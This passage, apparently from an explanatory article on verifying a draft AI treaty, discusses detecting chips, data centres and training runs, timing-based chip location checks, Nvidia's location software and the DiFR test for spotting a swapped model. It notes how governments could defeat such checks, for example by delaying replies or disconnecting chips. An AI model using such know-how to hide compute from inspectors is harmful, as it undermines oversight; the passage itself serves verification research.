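| Making chips | A few very large factories and their suppliers | Chips diverted after sale |
| Running large data centres | Construction, power lines, cooling equipment | Small sites inside ordinary buildings |
| Training a model | Heavy use of chips and electricity | Whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one |
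| Research | Staff, publications, some experiments | Ideas, code and small tests |

Larger training runs are harder to hide. At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100 chips, 1,000 of them would reach the draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. Including cooling, they would draw about 1.4 megawatts, no more than many factories use. A run a thousand times larger, finished in six months, would take about 63,000 chips and 90 megawatts. Satellites and electricity records would have a good chance of revealing the larger run but could easily miss the smaller one.

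To find existing chips, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, spying, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Four independent methods that each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation would together have about a 94 per cent chance. But a careful government would try to defeat them all with the same deception, so the real chance would be lower. Experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention also suggests that governments may hesitate to use challenge inspections, at least unless the treaty makes them routine.

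Research would be the hardest activity to police. The 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored could finish an experiment at the draft's lower limit of 10²² operations in about a week. Checks on research would depend on interviews and whistleblowers. Reporting a secret project would be far riskier for a Chinese engineer than for an American one, who could turn to courts and newspapers.

### Checks that engineers have shown to work

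Engineers can already estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 200 kilometres away. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not nearer. The chip also needs a secret key, or another machine could answer for it.

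In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that could use such delays to show roughly where its chips were running. Customers choose whether to install it. The software could help a company find stolen chips, but a government trying to hide a data centre would leave it out or disconnect the chips from the internet. A treaty could treat chips that don't report their location as missing and require their owners to account for them, but identifying those chips would still require a complete list of all chips.

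Checks on what chips are doing are less mature. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues compared a language model's output with what a trusted copy would have produced from the same random starting number. Within 300 tokens (fragments of text), they could reliably tell when someone had swapped in a cruder, compressed version of the model. An inspector could use a similar test to confirm that a data centre had run an approved model, but not to find out whether other chips in the building were secretly training a new one.

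Scher and colleagues propose doing this with tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips themselves, which engineers have not yet developed. Until then, inspectors would need continuing physical access. Like the factory sensor used for missiles, such a mechanism could report only whether a chip had stayed within the rules. But both governments would have to trust the design, and each would have years and a large budget to look for a way round it.

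### Between uranium and germs

Nuclear inspectors can count a physical material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. They can also test dust from a plant's walls for signs that it has made highly enriched uranium. Neither method works for germs, partly because a laboratory can grow a large stock from one vial.

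AI hardware is closer to uranium, because a large project needs thousands of chips that only a few factories can make. But chips leave no radioactive dust, and companies have already spread huge numbers of them across the world for legal purposes. AI software is closer to germs, because anyone who steals a finished model can copy it in minutes and carry it on a drive.

A superintelligence project would probably depend on its hardware for now, so AI is closer to nuclear material than to biology, and detecting the largest training runs looks feasible. It is much less certain that detection could reach the 97 per cent of the earlier example. As better methods reduce the number of chips required, inspectors will be able to count less of the project, and AI will become more like biology. Scher and colleagues also warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that chips will spread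 and that more suppliers will be able to make them.
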